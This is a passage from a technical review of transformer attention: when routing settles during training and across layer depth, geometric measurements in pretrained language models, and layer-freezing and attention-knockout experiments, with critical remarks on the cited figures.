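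The accuracy figures suggest that the entropies are in nats. An entropy of 2.077 bits would require the model to give its top symbol an average probability of at least 24%, yet that symbol was right only 20% of the time. In nats, the required probability is only 12.5%. If the units are nats, plain gradient descent covered about 9% of the distance from a uniform guess to the minimum loss, and the faster schedule covered about 44%. The model had learned something, since its 20% accuracy was above the 12.5% expected by chance, but the 2.3-fold speed-up describes only the first small part of learning.

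The near-uniform predictions resemble a plateau that *Focus and Dilution* derives for a similar task. Before the query and key matrices start to grow, the model can only predict each symbol's long-run frequency, whatever the current symbol is. In the eight-symbol chain, where distance wraps around in a circle, all symbols are equally common, so the predictions at the plateau are uniform.

The paper also reports no control run with a higher learning rate for the queries and keys, or for all parameters. A tenfold higher rate for the values means more learning per step, so the result cannot show that values need to learn faster than attention.

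### What the analysis leaves out

The calculation covers one head in one layer. Its formulas apply equally to a head in any layer once that head's error signal is known, so they cannot explain why routing would settle in early layers or why late layers would refine precision.

The model also has no residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward layers. In a deep network, a head's attention map can change even if its query and key matrices do not, because the layers below keep changing its inputs.

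Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient, so a small gradient does not always mean a small step. Even so, saturation can keep the attention map nearly constant while the parameters behind it are still changing. If one score rises by 0.1 relative to the other, a weight of 0.7 grows by about 0.02, but a weight of 0.99 grows by only about 0.001.

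### At the start, values come first

The same two formulas imply the opposite order at the beginning of training. The score gradient contains the values, through bᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ, but the value gradient does not. Until the values carry some useful information, attending more to one token than another does not help. If the values and the output matrix both start with entries around 0.01, value gradients are of order 0.01 and score gradients of order 0.0001.

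Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, solved a simple case. Their model receives T random vectors with d entries each and has to predict a fixed linear function of the last one. Let w measure how far the weights have learned the function, and let Δ be the last token's lead in attention score. Both start at zero. Near the start, with time τ measured in units of √d·T, they follow

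dw/dτ = 1 + Δ

dΔ/dτ = w

The weights w begin to learn immediately, but the attention lead Δ grows at a rate proportional to w. The solution is w = sinh τ and Δ = cosh τ − 1, so at τ = 0.1 the weights have reached 0.100 and the attention lead only 0.005. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau. The unit of time grows with sequence length, so longer sequences have longer plateaus. If the relevant token appears several times, the plateau shortens roughly in proportion to the number of appearances. Two-layer transformers trained with Adam showed similar sudden transitions, though these depended differently on sequence length.

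In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested the order of learning in translation models that combined a recurrent network (an LSTM) with attention. They froze attention at uniform weights and found that the models still learned which word translates to which. This knowledge predicted where a normally trained model would attend. On three translation datasets, the position with the most attention in the normal model was in the top 5% of positions ranked by word knowledge 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% or 7% by chance.

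The researchers then made word knowledge hard to acquire. The task was to copy a sequence, but every sequence contained the same 40 words in a different order, so each input word appeared equally often with each output word. Some of the 20 training runs failed. When the 40 words were drawn from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded. This is good evidence that word knowledge drives attention in these models, but such knowledge is not always enough. When the task was to rearrange the words by a fixed random rule, the models always failed, even though the same knowledge was available.

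Snell and colleagues relate this order to IBM Model 1, a classic translation algorithm. It starts from uniform alignments between words, counts which words occur together, and only then works out which input word explains each output word. IBM Model 1 is an application of expectation–maximisation, so the comparison Agarwal and colleagues make with expectation–maximisation fits a process in which content comes first just as well.

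*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) found the same order in transformers when all the weights start small. When the loss is expanded in powers of the starting size, the leading term contains the value and feed-forward matrices but not the queries and keys, so the value and feed-forward matrices grow first. The loss then plateaus while the queries and keys become active and the other matrices barely change. The proof covers only one layer and two-way classification, but both layers of a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text went through the same stages, so the experiment gives no sign of a difference by depth.

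These results are consistent with a late period in which only the values improve, but not with a general rule that routing is learned first. They also conflict with the reason Agarwal and colleagues give for their faster value schedule, which is that value gradients tend to be smaller than routing gradients early in training.

### Learning rates decide when attention stops

If training fixes values first, attention may stop changing because the values have already removed most of the error. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) described such a freeze in *Scan and Snap*, before the frame–precision account existed. They analysed a one-layer transformer, assuming that the layer producing the predictions learns much faster than attention. Attention starts out uniform, moves away from tokens that appear in many contexts and concentrates on distinctive ones. It then changes so slowly that it appears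 frozen, although its gradient never reaches zero. A higher learning rate for the prediction layer makes the freeze happen earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) varies the two rates directly. In its one-layer model, where α is the total attention on relevant tokens, the growth rate of the query–key weights contains the factor α − α², the same saturation term as in the two-token example. It is also multiplied by the size of the output–value weights, which starts at zero, so the query–key weights again cannot grow until the output–value weights do.

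Before saturation, the output–value weights grow in proportion to ln t and the query–key weights in proportion to r(ln t)², where t is training time and r is the query–key learning rate divided by the output–value rate. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the output–value weights double while the query–key weights quadruple. In simulations with r = 100, nearly all the attention ended up on relevant tokens. With r = 0.01, attention stayed close to uniform, but the loss fell to zero.

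The researchers also held α fixed and trained only the output and value matrices. In one version of the model, the loss came close to zero with only 20% of the attention on relevant tokens, and sharper attention brought little further benefit above 40%. In this case, attention stops changing because little error remains to train either attention or the values. An attention map that stabilises for this reason does not produce the frame–precision pattern, in which accuracy continues to improve.

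On real tasks, Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised only the query–key learning rate. The last column of the table gives the share of examples in which much of the attention fell on tokens that human annotators marked as relevant.

| Task | Increase in query–key rate | Test score | Examples with focused attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD, six layers) | 20-fold | 56.1 to 56.9 | 12.7% to 43.0% |
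| Subject–verb agreement (one layer) | 100-fold | 92.4 to 93.4 | 41.7% to 76.9% |
| Hate-speech detection (HateXplain, one layer) | 30-fold | 55.7 to 56.9 | 0% to 43.5% |

Attention became much more focused, while test scores hardly changed. So the pattern attention settles on depends partly on the optimiser's settings, not only on what the task requires.

This seems to contradict the eight-symbol simulation, in which Agarwal and colleagues report more focused attention when the values learn faster. The two findings may describe different stages of training. Early on, values that learn faster give attention something to select sooner. By the time two models have reached the same low loss, attention has less left to do in the one whose values learned faster. The simulation's summary figures measure how sharp the predictions are, not how focused attention is, so they cannot show whether this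 explanation is right.

### Attention that settles and then moves again

Attention can also stay stable for a while and then change. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with three heads on sequences where each token depends on the previous 12. The most recent four tokens matter most, the four before them matter less and the oldest four matter least.

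Around step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. To find out what the model had learned at each stage, the researchers compared its predictions with those of models that could use only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each limited model in turn. It therefore learned each attention pattern together with the values that use it, instead of learning all the routing first and all the values afterwards.

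A simplified version of the model shows how a settled head can shift its attention to a new position. When a head attends almost entirely to one position, saturation keeps its attention weights nearly fixed while its values change faster. The values begin to take on the feature that belongs to another position. Since the head still attends to its old position, this adds an error to the output, and the values of the other heads shift to cancel it. The head's attention then moves to the new position, and the correction fades. Early in this process, the attention maps are stable while the values change, as in the frame–precision dissociation, but here the changes in the values lead to a new routing pattern.

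The transformers completed fewer stages when trained on smaller datasets, and with 600 training sequences they gave the oldest group very little attention. Attention can therefore settle permanently on an incomplete pattern.

*Focus and Dilution* reports similar reversals in a one-layer model trained on ordinary text. Attention first concentrates on very common tokens, then spreads out as the token embeddings change, and the cycle repeats for less common tokens. In one example from Wikipedia text, attention from the word "continue" concentrated on the blank space between words, spread out, and then settled on the word itself. Two checkpoints from the same stage of such a run could have nearly identical attention maps, so comparing them would not show whether the routing was final.

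## Geometric measurements in pretrained language models

Nobody can compute the correct posterior for ordinary text, so researchers cannot measure a pretrained language model's precision as they can in a known-posterior task. Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) instead looked for the internal patterns they had found in small models. Their paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, is the third in the series behind the frame–precision account. It covers nine pretrained models, from 410 million parameters (Pythia-410M) to about 14 billion (Qwen2.5-14B) and 16 billion (DeepSeek-V2-Lite).

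The researchers measured how the last layer's values vary between prompts, how close the columns of the key matrices are to orthogonal, and how much attention entropy falls from the first layer to the last.

### Values in the last layer

The first measurement used 75 prompts from Wikipedia, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions, with 15 at each of five levels of uncertainty about the next token. At the final token of each prompt, the value vectors of all the heads in the last layer were joined into one long vector. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which these long vectors varied most. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the points lie close to a line. In the small models, the first direction accounted for 84% to 90% of the variance, and the points were in order of predictive entropy.

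On the mixed prompts, the first two directions together held 14% of the variance in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 51% in Llama-3.2-1B, 61% in Phi-2 and 99.7% in Pythia-410M. Aggarwal and colleagues expected prompts on a single subject to require a single kind of inference, which would bring the points closer to a line. With mathematics prompts only, the share rose to 74% in Llama-3.2-1B and roughly doubled or more in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, but it barely changed in Phi-2 and Pythia-410M. The researchers note that a single subject also has a narrower vocabulary, which could concentrate the variance by itself.

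All these shares are well above chance. With 75 random vectors as wide as Pythia-410M's, the first direction would hold about 2% of the variance, and the researchers allow for 5%. But random vectors are easy to beat, because any difference between prompts, such as code against prose, also concentrates the variance. The correlation between the first direction and the entropy of the prediction is a better test. Its absolute value, used because the method leaves the sign arbitrary, was 0.59 on mixed prompts and 0.51 on mathematics in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.32 and 0.14 in Pythia-410M, and 0.34 and 0.16 in Phi-2. If the mathematics sets also contained 75 prompts, 0.14 and 0.16 are too small to distinguish from chance.

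The figures for Pythia-410M are also inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues report the first direction's share as both 79.6% and 12% to 25% on mixed prompts, and as both 58% and 81% on mathematics prompts. Depending on which figures are compared, restricting the prompts to mathematics either lowers the share or raises it sharply.

A larger problem is that the measurement uses the final token's own value vector. This vector enters a head's output only in proportion to the attention the token gives itself. The model also computes it from the residual stream before the last layer's attention acts, so if the values are ordered by entropy, the information about uncertainty had already reached the last layer. The measurement therefore cannot show that the last layer refined that information.

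Measuring a single layer also cannot show change over depth, which is what claims (a) and (c) are about. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares many layers. It averages a model's activations at each value of a feature, such as entropy or surprise, and the averages form an ordered curve. In a base model (one trained only to predict text), the shape of these curves stayed similar from about layer 10 to layer 60, so the ordering seems to form in the early layers. Comparing shapes would miss small gains in accuracy, so this result does not rule out late refinement.

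### Keys that are less orthogonal than chance

Each column of a head's key matrix yields one entry of the key. Aggarwal and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine between columns within each head. They interpret low cosines as a sign that the columns form a frame of separate directions for separate hypotheses. Strictly, orthogonal columns mean that the entries of a key respond to different features of the residual stream, and different tokens can still have similar keys.

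The columns have as many entries as the residual stream, so the formula for random vectors gives a chance value for each model.

| Model | Width of the stream | Chance value | Trained keys in most layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.016 | 0.034 to 0.051 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

The trained columns are less orthogonal than random ones, by a factor of two to three in Phi-2 and eight to ten in Llama-3.2-1B. Aggarwal and colleagues nevertheless report a 2- to 10-fold improvement, because they compare the trained keys' cosines with values of 0.35 to 0.45 at the start of training. Those starting values are puzzling because standard methods draw the initial weights independently, which should put the cosines near chance. The researchers attribute the difference to the initialisation scheme but do not trace how it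 arises.

The researchers also give other values for chance. In one passage they put the cosines of random matrices at 0.40 to 0.45, and in another they apply the formula to the head width of 64 and get 0.11. Even compared with 0.11, the keys of Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B are no more orthogonal than chance.

The cosines also depend partly on a choice of basis that does not affect attention. Mixing the columns of a key matrix and undoing the mixing in the query matrix leaves every attention score unchanged, so two heads with identical attention could have different key cosines. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, allows fewer such mixings in these models but does not rule them all out.

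### The fall in attention entropy

The third measurement bears most directly on routing. Aggarwal and colleagues computed the entropy of each head's attention at the final token, averaged it over the heads in each layer, and compared the first layer with the last. For example, a fall from 4 bits to 0.72 bits is an 82% reduction, equivalent to going from 16 equally weighted tokens to fewer than two.

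| Model | Type of attention | Fall from first to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Standard | 86% |
| Pythia-410M | Standard | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query, 7 query heads per key head | 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Standard | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grouped-query, 4 query heads per key head | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Grouped-query, 5 query heads per key head | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Latent | 5% |

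Attention entropy fell by 85% to 90% in the small models, and the drops in Phi-2 and Pythia-410M were close to that. However, one passage describes focusing as weak in Pythia-410M and strong in Llama-3.2-1B, while the table shows the opposite.

A large fall in attention entropy in late layers poses a problem for claim (a), that routing settles early in depth. Aggarwal and colleagues report that attention becomes much sharper in the last three or four layers, so attention weights are still changing there. But entropy doesn't distinguish between late heads that narrow their attention to fewer of the same tokens, which is a borderline case for the claim, and late heads that turn to new tokens, which would count against it.

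The result also depends on which layers are chosen as the two end points. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention entropy in Llama-3-8B is high in the middle layers and lower in the later ones, except the final one. Aggarwal and colleagues themselves describe Pythia-12B as non-monotone, with an early collapse, broader attention in the middle and sharpening at the end.

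Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, provide an independent check by averaging over many positions in the text. In three Pythia models, including Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, later layers had lower attention entropy on average, but some early heads were concentrated too. In OLMo-2-13B, an open model with a different design, the most concentrated heads were in early layers, including layer 1. Heads in the same layer can therefore differ widely, even in models where average entropy falls with depth.

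Low entropy may also come from attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but pass on almost nothing. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that sinks form at layer 5 of Pythia-410M regardless of the text, and that attention entropy drops abruptly when they appear. They also note that row entropy, the measure used here, is similarly low for heads that attend to a sink and heads that attend to the previous token. Some of the 82% fall could thus come from heads that have stopped contributing or that follow position, rather than from heads that have narrowed down the evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues did not separate these cases.

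### Attention scores late in training

Liu and colleagues also measured the standard deviation β of each head's attention scores at successive training checkpoints, which bears on claim (b), that routing settles early in training. In heads with concentrated attention, β was still growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of training time τ, which weights each step by its learning rate. At that rate, β doubles only when τ grows eightfold.

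Their explanation starts from a head that should put nearly all its attention on one token. Once its scores are large, most of its remaining errors come from close calls, in which two tokens have almost equal scores. The share of cases that are still ambiguous shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so the loss L does too. Gradient descent then gives

dβ/dτ = −dL/dβ ∝ 1/β²

which means that β³ grows in proportion to τ.

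In a simplified model of attention, the value matrices stopped changing at about the time this slow growth began, while the key matrix kept growing. The frame–precision account predicts the opposite order. The attention scores also grow across Pythia's checkpoints, but Liu and colleagues judged the cube-root rate by eye and did not report whether the values in those models had stopped changing. A weaker form of claim (b) could still be true, because larger scores sharpen a head's attention without necessarily changing which token ranks first.

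### Grouped-query and latent attention

Many recent models change the attention mechanism to save memory. While generating text, a standard transformer stores a separate key and value for every earlier token in every head. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads and 8 key–value heads, so each group of four query heads shares the same keys and values. The four heads can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ.

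Latent attention compresses the residual stream at each position into a shorter vector and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the stream has 2,048 entries and the compressed vector has 512. The resulting keys are close to random, with an average cosine of 0.043 in each of the 27 layers, compared with 0.035 expected by chance for vectors confined to 512 dimensions.

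Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the smaller falls in attention entropy largely to these designs. Sharing keys cannot be the whole explanation. Attention entropy falls further in Qwen2.5-7B, which shares each key head among seven query heads, than in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which does not share key heads, and much further than in Qwen2.5-14B, which shares them less. They suggest that Qwen2.5-14B spreads the narrowing over 48 layers instead of 28. But the measure covers the whole stack, so spreading the same fall over more layers would not reduce the total.

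The number of layers and heads may still matter. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found very similar head-by-head patterns of attention entropy in two Qwen3 models that differ in width but have the same number of layers and heads. Llama-3.2-1B had a different pattern.

The evidence on latent attention is stronger, because DeepSeek-LLM-7B comes from the same developer as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and shows a fall of 51%, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, DeepSeek-V2-Lite also uses a mixture of experts, in which a small network selects a few of many feed-forward blocks for each token, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of latent attention from that of the mixture of experts.

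In the Mistral family, attention entropy fell by only 20% to 30%, often unevenly. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to recent tokens, and to the mixture-of-experts design of one of the models. But Mistral-7B's window spans 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't exclude any tokens in a shorter prompt.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that weak focusing does not count against their account, because strong focusing is sufficient for Bayesian updating in models with standard attention but may not be necessary in other architectures. This is a reasonable warning against judging a model's inference by its attention entropy. It also makes the measurement a weak test of their account, since a large fall in entropy supports it but a small fall does not count against it. They report no results for Mistral on their test of updating, so they have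 not shown that Mistral updates well without focusing.

They also describe the contrast between intact geometry and weak focusing as a case of the frame–precision dissociation, which changes what the term means. In the small models, attention was stable while the values kept improving, but in the pretrained models the values and keys are stable and attention varies.

### Evidence supplied in the prompt

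To test whether models update as evidence accumulates, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. They compared the entropy of each model's prediction with the entropy from a Bayesian calculation. They also tracked how the last layer's vectors moved along their main direction as the number of examples grew.

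| Model | Average entropy error (bits) | Correlation of the main direction with the Bayesian entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

For Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers used the last layer's hidden states instead of its values, so their rows are not directly comparable with the others. In four of the five models, the main direction clearly tracks the evidence. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the largest error, the weakest correlation and the smallest fall in attention entropy, which fits the idea that focusing attention helps a model update. But among the other four models, a larger fall does not go with a smaller error. Entropy falls by 82% in Pythia-410M, which has the worst calibration of the four, and by 65% in Qwen2.5-7B, which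 has the best.

Four of the five models have average errors above 0.30 bits, which is the largest error a model would make if it ignored the evidence and always answered 50/50. In the Bayesian calculation, an unknown rate θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each label is positive with probability 0.1 + 0.8θ. With no examples, the next label is 50% likely to be positive, and the entropy is 1 bit. After eight positive labels in a row, the probability is 81% and the entropy is 0.70 bits, which is 0.30 bits below that of a 50/50 answer.

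This comparison assumes that the standard is the entropy of the next label. Aggarwal and colleagues define the standard as the entropy of the posterior over θ, a continuous quantity that isn't directly comparable with the entropy of a prediction about tokens. They describe a simpler calculation in another passage, so the exact standard is uncertain.

The controls give some evidence that the movement along the main direction depends on what the examples contain. The movement largely disappeared when the examples were masked or their labels were shuffled among the words. Shuffling doesn't change the prompt's length, so length alone cannot explain the movement.

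The shuffling result does not fit the Bayesian calculation, though, because that calculation only counts positive and negative labels, and shuffling does not change the counts. The models may instead respond to whether the labels match the meanings of the words, which they learned in training. A third control replaced tokens with unrelated ones and left the movement intact, but the researchers describe it both as replacing the words and as replacing the labels. The result fits this explanation if they replaced the labels, but counts against it if they replaced the words.

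Other work supports the broader claim that language models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* tested models on sequences of biased coin flips and found that their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating. The magnitude of attention had a negligible effect on the inference, which does not support a central role for focusing. Dalal and colleagues' follow-up on kinds of codes found that leading commercial models were also broadly Bayesian, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of a small transformer trained for the task. That ratio is approximate because the researchers relied on the commercial models' top five probabilities and on small samples.

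### Removing the entropy direction

A direction that tracks uncertainty need not be one that the model uses. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M by removing the direction while the model processed the labelled-word prompts. They used 200 prompts to find the main direction u of the values in each layer, and then tested the effect on 300 others. The intervention replaces each value vector v with

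v − (v·u)u

which subtracts the part of v that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

Removing the entropy direction at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in the same run reduced its correlation with the entropy of the model's prediction from 0.27 to 0.07. Yet the calibration error and the correlation with the Bayesian answer changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions at the same layers left the geometry intact and slightly improved calibration. Single-layer experiments gave a similar result. Removing the entropy direction at layer 12 or 23 brought its correlation with the prediction's entropy close to zero, but did not consistently harm calibration more than removing a random direction did.

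Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the geometry is a trace of the model's inference, not the mechanism that performs it. An observer can read uncertainty from these values, but the model does not depend on them. This finding is their strongest evidence about function, and it undercuts their statements elsewhere that models "use" the geometry during inference. It also weakens the case for extending the frame–precision account to pretrained models, because that account places precision in the values.

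Subtracting the whole component along u should leave nothing in that direction, yet a correlation of 0.07 remained. The researchers found u after rescaling each entry of the values. If they then subtracted it from values they had not rescaled, part of the signal would have survived, which could explain the correlation. The test is also limited because the direction was only weakly related to the prediction's entropy to begin with.

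The residual stream also still carried information about uncertainty past each attention layer, so the feed-forward layers could use it despite the intervention. If the researchers changed only the final token's values, as their notation suggests, the change could affect the prediction only through that token's attention to itself. Finally, Pythia-410M had a calibration error of 0.44 bits before any intervention, so the intervention had little accurate behaviour to disrupt. The same test would be more informative in Qwen2.5-7B, which had the smallest error and one of the strongest correlations.

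## Cutting later layers off from earlier tokens

If routing is complete by some layer k, the layers above k should still produce the right answer when they can no longer read earlier tokens. Cutting off this access tests claim (a), that routing settles early in depth, more directly than measuring attention entropy does. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They proposed that a language model works in two phases, with the lower layers gathering information from earlier tokens and the upper layers processing it at the current position.

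They tested three general models with 32 layers (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) and a model specialised for mathematics, Llemma 7B. The general models had to name the capitals of 194 countries, summarise 100 news articles and answer 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in an accompanying paragraph. Llemma had to add and subtract single-digit numbers. None of the models received further training, so they could not adapt to the changes.

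### Five interventions

| Intervention at layer k | What the layers above k can still read from earlier tokens |
|---|---|
| Replace each earlier token's vector with a random one of the same length | Nothing |
| Shuffle the entries of each earlier token's vector | Nothing usable |
| Freeze each earlier token's vector as it was at layer k | Everything it contained at layer k |
| Replace the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt | Everything except the original country at that position |
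| Skip attention in all layers above k | Nothing |

Freezing and noise test different things. After freezing, each layer above k still applies its own key and value matrices to the earlier tokens' frozen vectors, so layer 25 can extract something from "Italy" that layer 20 did not. Even a model that fetched all its information in the last layer could pass the freezing test if the earlier tokens needed no processing after layer k, so passing shows only that they didn't. A model can fail because those tokens did need more processing, or because the late key and value matrices work badly on vectors from middle layers.

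Replacing the vectors at earlier tokens with random noise removes the information they held. If the model still answers correctly, the current position must already have held what the model needed, which strongly supports claim (a). A failure is harder to interpret, because random vectors also disturb the heads that attend to them. For example, if a random vector replaces an attention sink, a head that normally attends mostly to the sink may add a large, meaningless output to the residual stream.

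### Where the models became robust

The table gives the layer from which each model roughly matched its normal performance.

| Task and model | Freezing | Random or shuffled vectors | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | about 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | about 29 | never |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | never fully | never fully |
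| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | never fully | never fully |
| Summaries, Llama 2 | 20 | never | never |

The results on capitals fit the two-phase account best. All three models tolerated freezing from about half depth and noise in roughly the top 30% of layers. In almost every case, accuracy was near chance below a critical layer and rose sharply above it. This layer ranged from layer 8, for freezing in Llama 2, to layer 25, for shuffling in Yi.

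Swapping countries gave a similar result. The models answered "Paris" when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz inserted "France" in the lower two thirds of the layers, but still answered "Rome" when they inserted it in the top third. This intervention is gentler than noise because the model could have produced the new vector itself. On its own, the swap doesn't rule out that late layers read "Italy" from a later token that had already copied it. The noise result rules that out for capitals, since noise erased every earlier position at once.

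### Arithmetic and reading comprehension

Llemma's arithmetic fell to chance whenever the researchers skipped attention in the late layers. They suggest that the model needs attention in every layer because every token in a sum matters. But their noise results show that in the last few layers, Llemma could answer about as well as before without the contents of any earlier position, so missing digits cannot explain the collapse there. Skipping attention also removes whatever a head reads from the current position and any roughly constant amount it adds to the residual stream. Losing either could have caused the collapse.

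The layers just above the middle provide better evidence against claim (a). From layer 16 to about layer 28, Llemma's accuracy held up under freezing but not under noise. The simplest explanation is that the digits need no further processing after layer 16, but the model keeps reading them for another dozen layers. Accuracy under noise also rose gradually with k instead of jumping at one layer, which suggests that the reading is spread over many layers. The pattern was similar for sums of two and three numbers, although Llemma got about 80% of the two-number sums right and only 50% of the three-number sums.

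On SQuAD, Mistral matched its normal performance under freezing, the mildest of the general interventions, only when the freezing began at about layer 30 of 32. It never fully recovered under noise. Yi tolerated freezing from layer 25 but not noise, though accuracy in both models rose from chance somewhere between layers 15 and 23. Mistral had passed the freezing test on capitals at about half depth, so its late matrices can use frozen vectors well enough to answer a simple question. The difference probably comes from the task, because a model copying a phrase from a paragraph must find the next word at every step, and one wrong word spoils an exact match.

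However, later layers do not always benefit from reading earlier tokens. Llama 2 scored slightly above its normal level on SQuAD under some late interventions. On news summaries, it matched its normal level when frozen from layer 20, and Mistral came close, but noise substantially lowered both models' scores.

### Blocking particular connections

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already used a more selective intervention, attention knockout. It sets the attention scores between two chosen positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives that connection a weight of zero. The later position can still read the rest of the text. They applied it to sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", and blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats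 Music") or the words expressing the relation.

The experiment used about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly. It blocked access to earlier tokens in nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, and in five of GPT-J's 28. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by up to 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The subject mattered most in the middle-upper layers, and the relation mattered at lower layers than the subject, whichever came first in the sentence.

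From these and other interventions, Geva and colleagues inferred three steps. First, early feed-forward layers add related facts to the subject's last token. The relation then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

This order is compatible with a two-phase account in which the first phase lasts well past the middle of the stack. It fits less well with the idea that late layers only adjust magnitude, because many of the extracting heads stored links between subjects and facts in their own matrices. The value pathway of such a head could read a vector for "Beats Music" and supply the answer "Apple" itself.

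Knockout can understate how much a model depends on a connection. It stops the last position from reading a token directly within one window of layers, but information can still arrive before or after the window, or through another token. Each window also covers nearly a fifth of the model's depth, which limits how precisely knockout can locate a step.

Newer models may divide the early work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked whole sublayers in later model families and found that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to recall at the last token of the subject. Enrichment still happens early in these models, but attention does more of it.

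### Freezing holds up in newer models, isolation does not

Later work repeated the freezing result in newer and much larger models, mainly to save computing time. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and freezing lets prompt tokens skip the upper layers. *SwiftKV* (Qiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied this to models with 3 billion to 405 billion parameters, retraining only the query, key and value matrices of the skipped layers.

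When prompt tokens skipped the top half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, its average score on seven benchmarks fell from 73.7 to 72.7. When they skipped the top 62.5%, it fell to 66.1. Most other models lost no more than one or two points when prompt tokens skipped 40% to 50% of the layers, but Qwen2.5-14B lost 7.4 points at 50%.

In a more extreme version, all 16 upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B shared a single set of keys and values, and the average was still 70.2. The frame–precision account assigns refinement to the value pathway, but this result suggests that separate late value matrices contribute little, at least after retraining. Precision could still have fallen without lowering scores on benchmarks that count right answers.

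In *POP*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) froze prompt tokens without retraining the models. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, freezing them in roughly the top third of layers lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.4 points, Qwen3-VL-8B by 1.3 and Gemma-3-12B by 0.5. Losses were similar on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Csordás and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they skipped late layers at earlier positions in Llama 3.1 70B.

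Harsher versions in Qwen3-VL-8B show where this robustness ends.

| Treatment of prompt tokens | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| Frozen for the top third | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| Frozen for the top 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Frozen for the top half | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| Frozen for the top 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |
| Hidden from the top third | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The half-depth threshold from the capitals task therefore doesn't apply to every task. HotpotQA probably needs more layers because prompt tokens in different documents have to exchange information before the answer begins.

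In the last row, the top third of the layers could attend only to the final prompt token and the tokens the model had generated. Accuracy collapsed, though it had remained good when the same layers could attend to frozen prompt vectors. This is the most direct evidence from a recent model against claim (a), because the late layers still had to attend to the prompt even though its vectors needed no further processing after two thirds of the depth.

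One alternative explanation is that hiding the prompt also hid its first token, the usual attention sink. Heads that normally attend mostly to the sink would then have to spread their attention over other tokens, which could disrupt the output even if those heads used no information from the prompt. Hiding everything except the first token would distinguish the two explanations. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also overwrote the first token in their noise experiments on capitals without harming the answers, so losing a sink does not always disrupt the output, though their models were older and their answers much shorter.

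As of late 2026, there is good evidence across model families that the prompt needs little further processing in the top third of layers. The stronger claim, that late layers can do without earlier tokens entirely, rests mainly on tests with short factual answers. In the GSM8K tests, He, Fu and colleagues froze only the prompt. Every token of the model's written reasoning still passed through all the layers, so the results do not show whether earlier reasoning steps need processing in the late layers.

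### Keeping only a few tokens in long contexts

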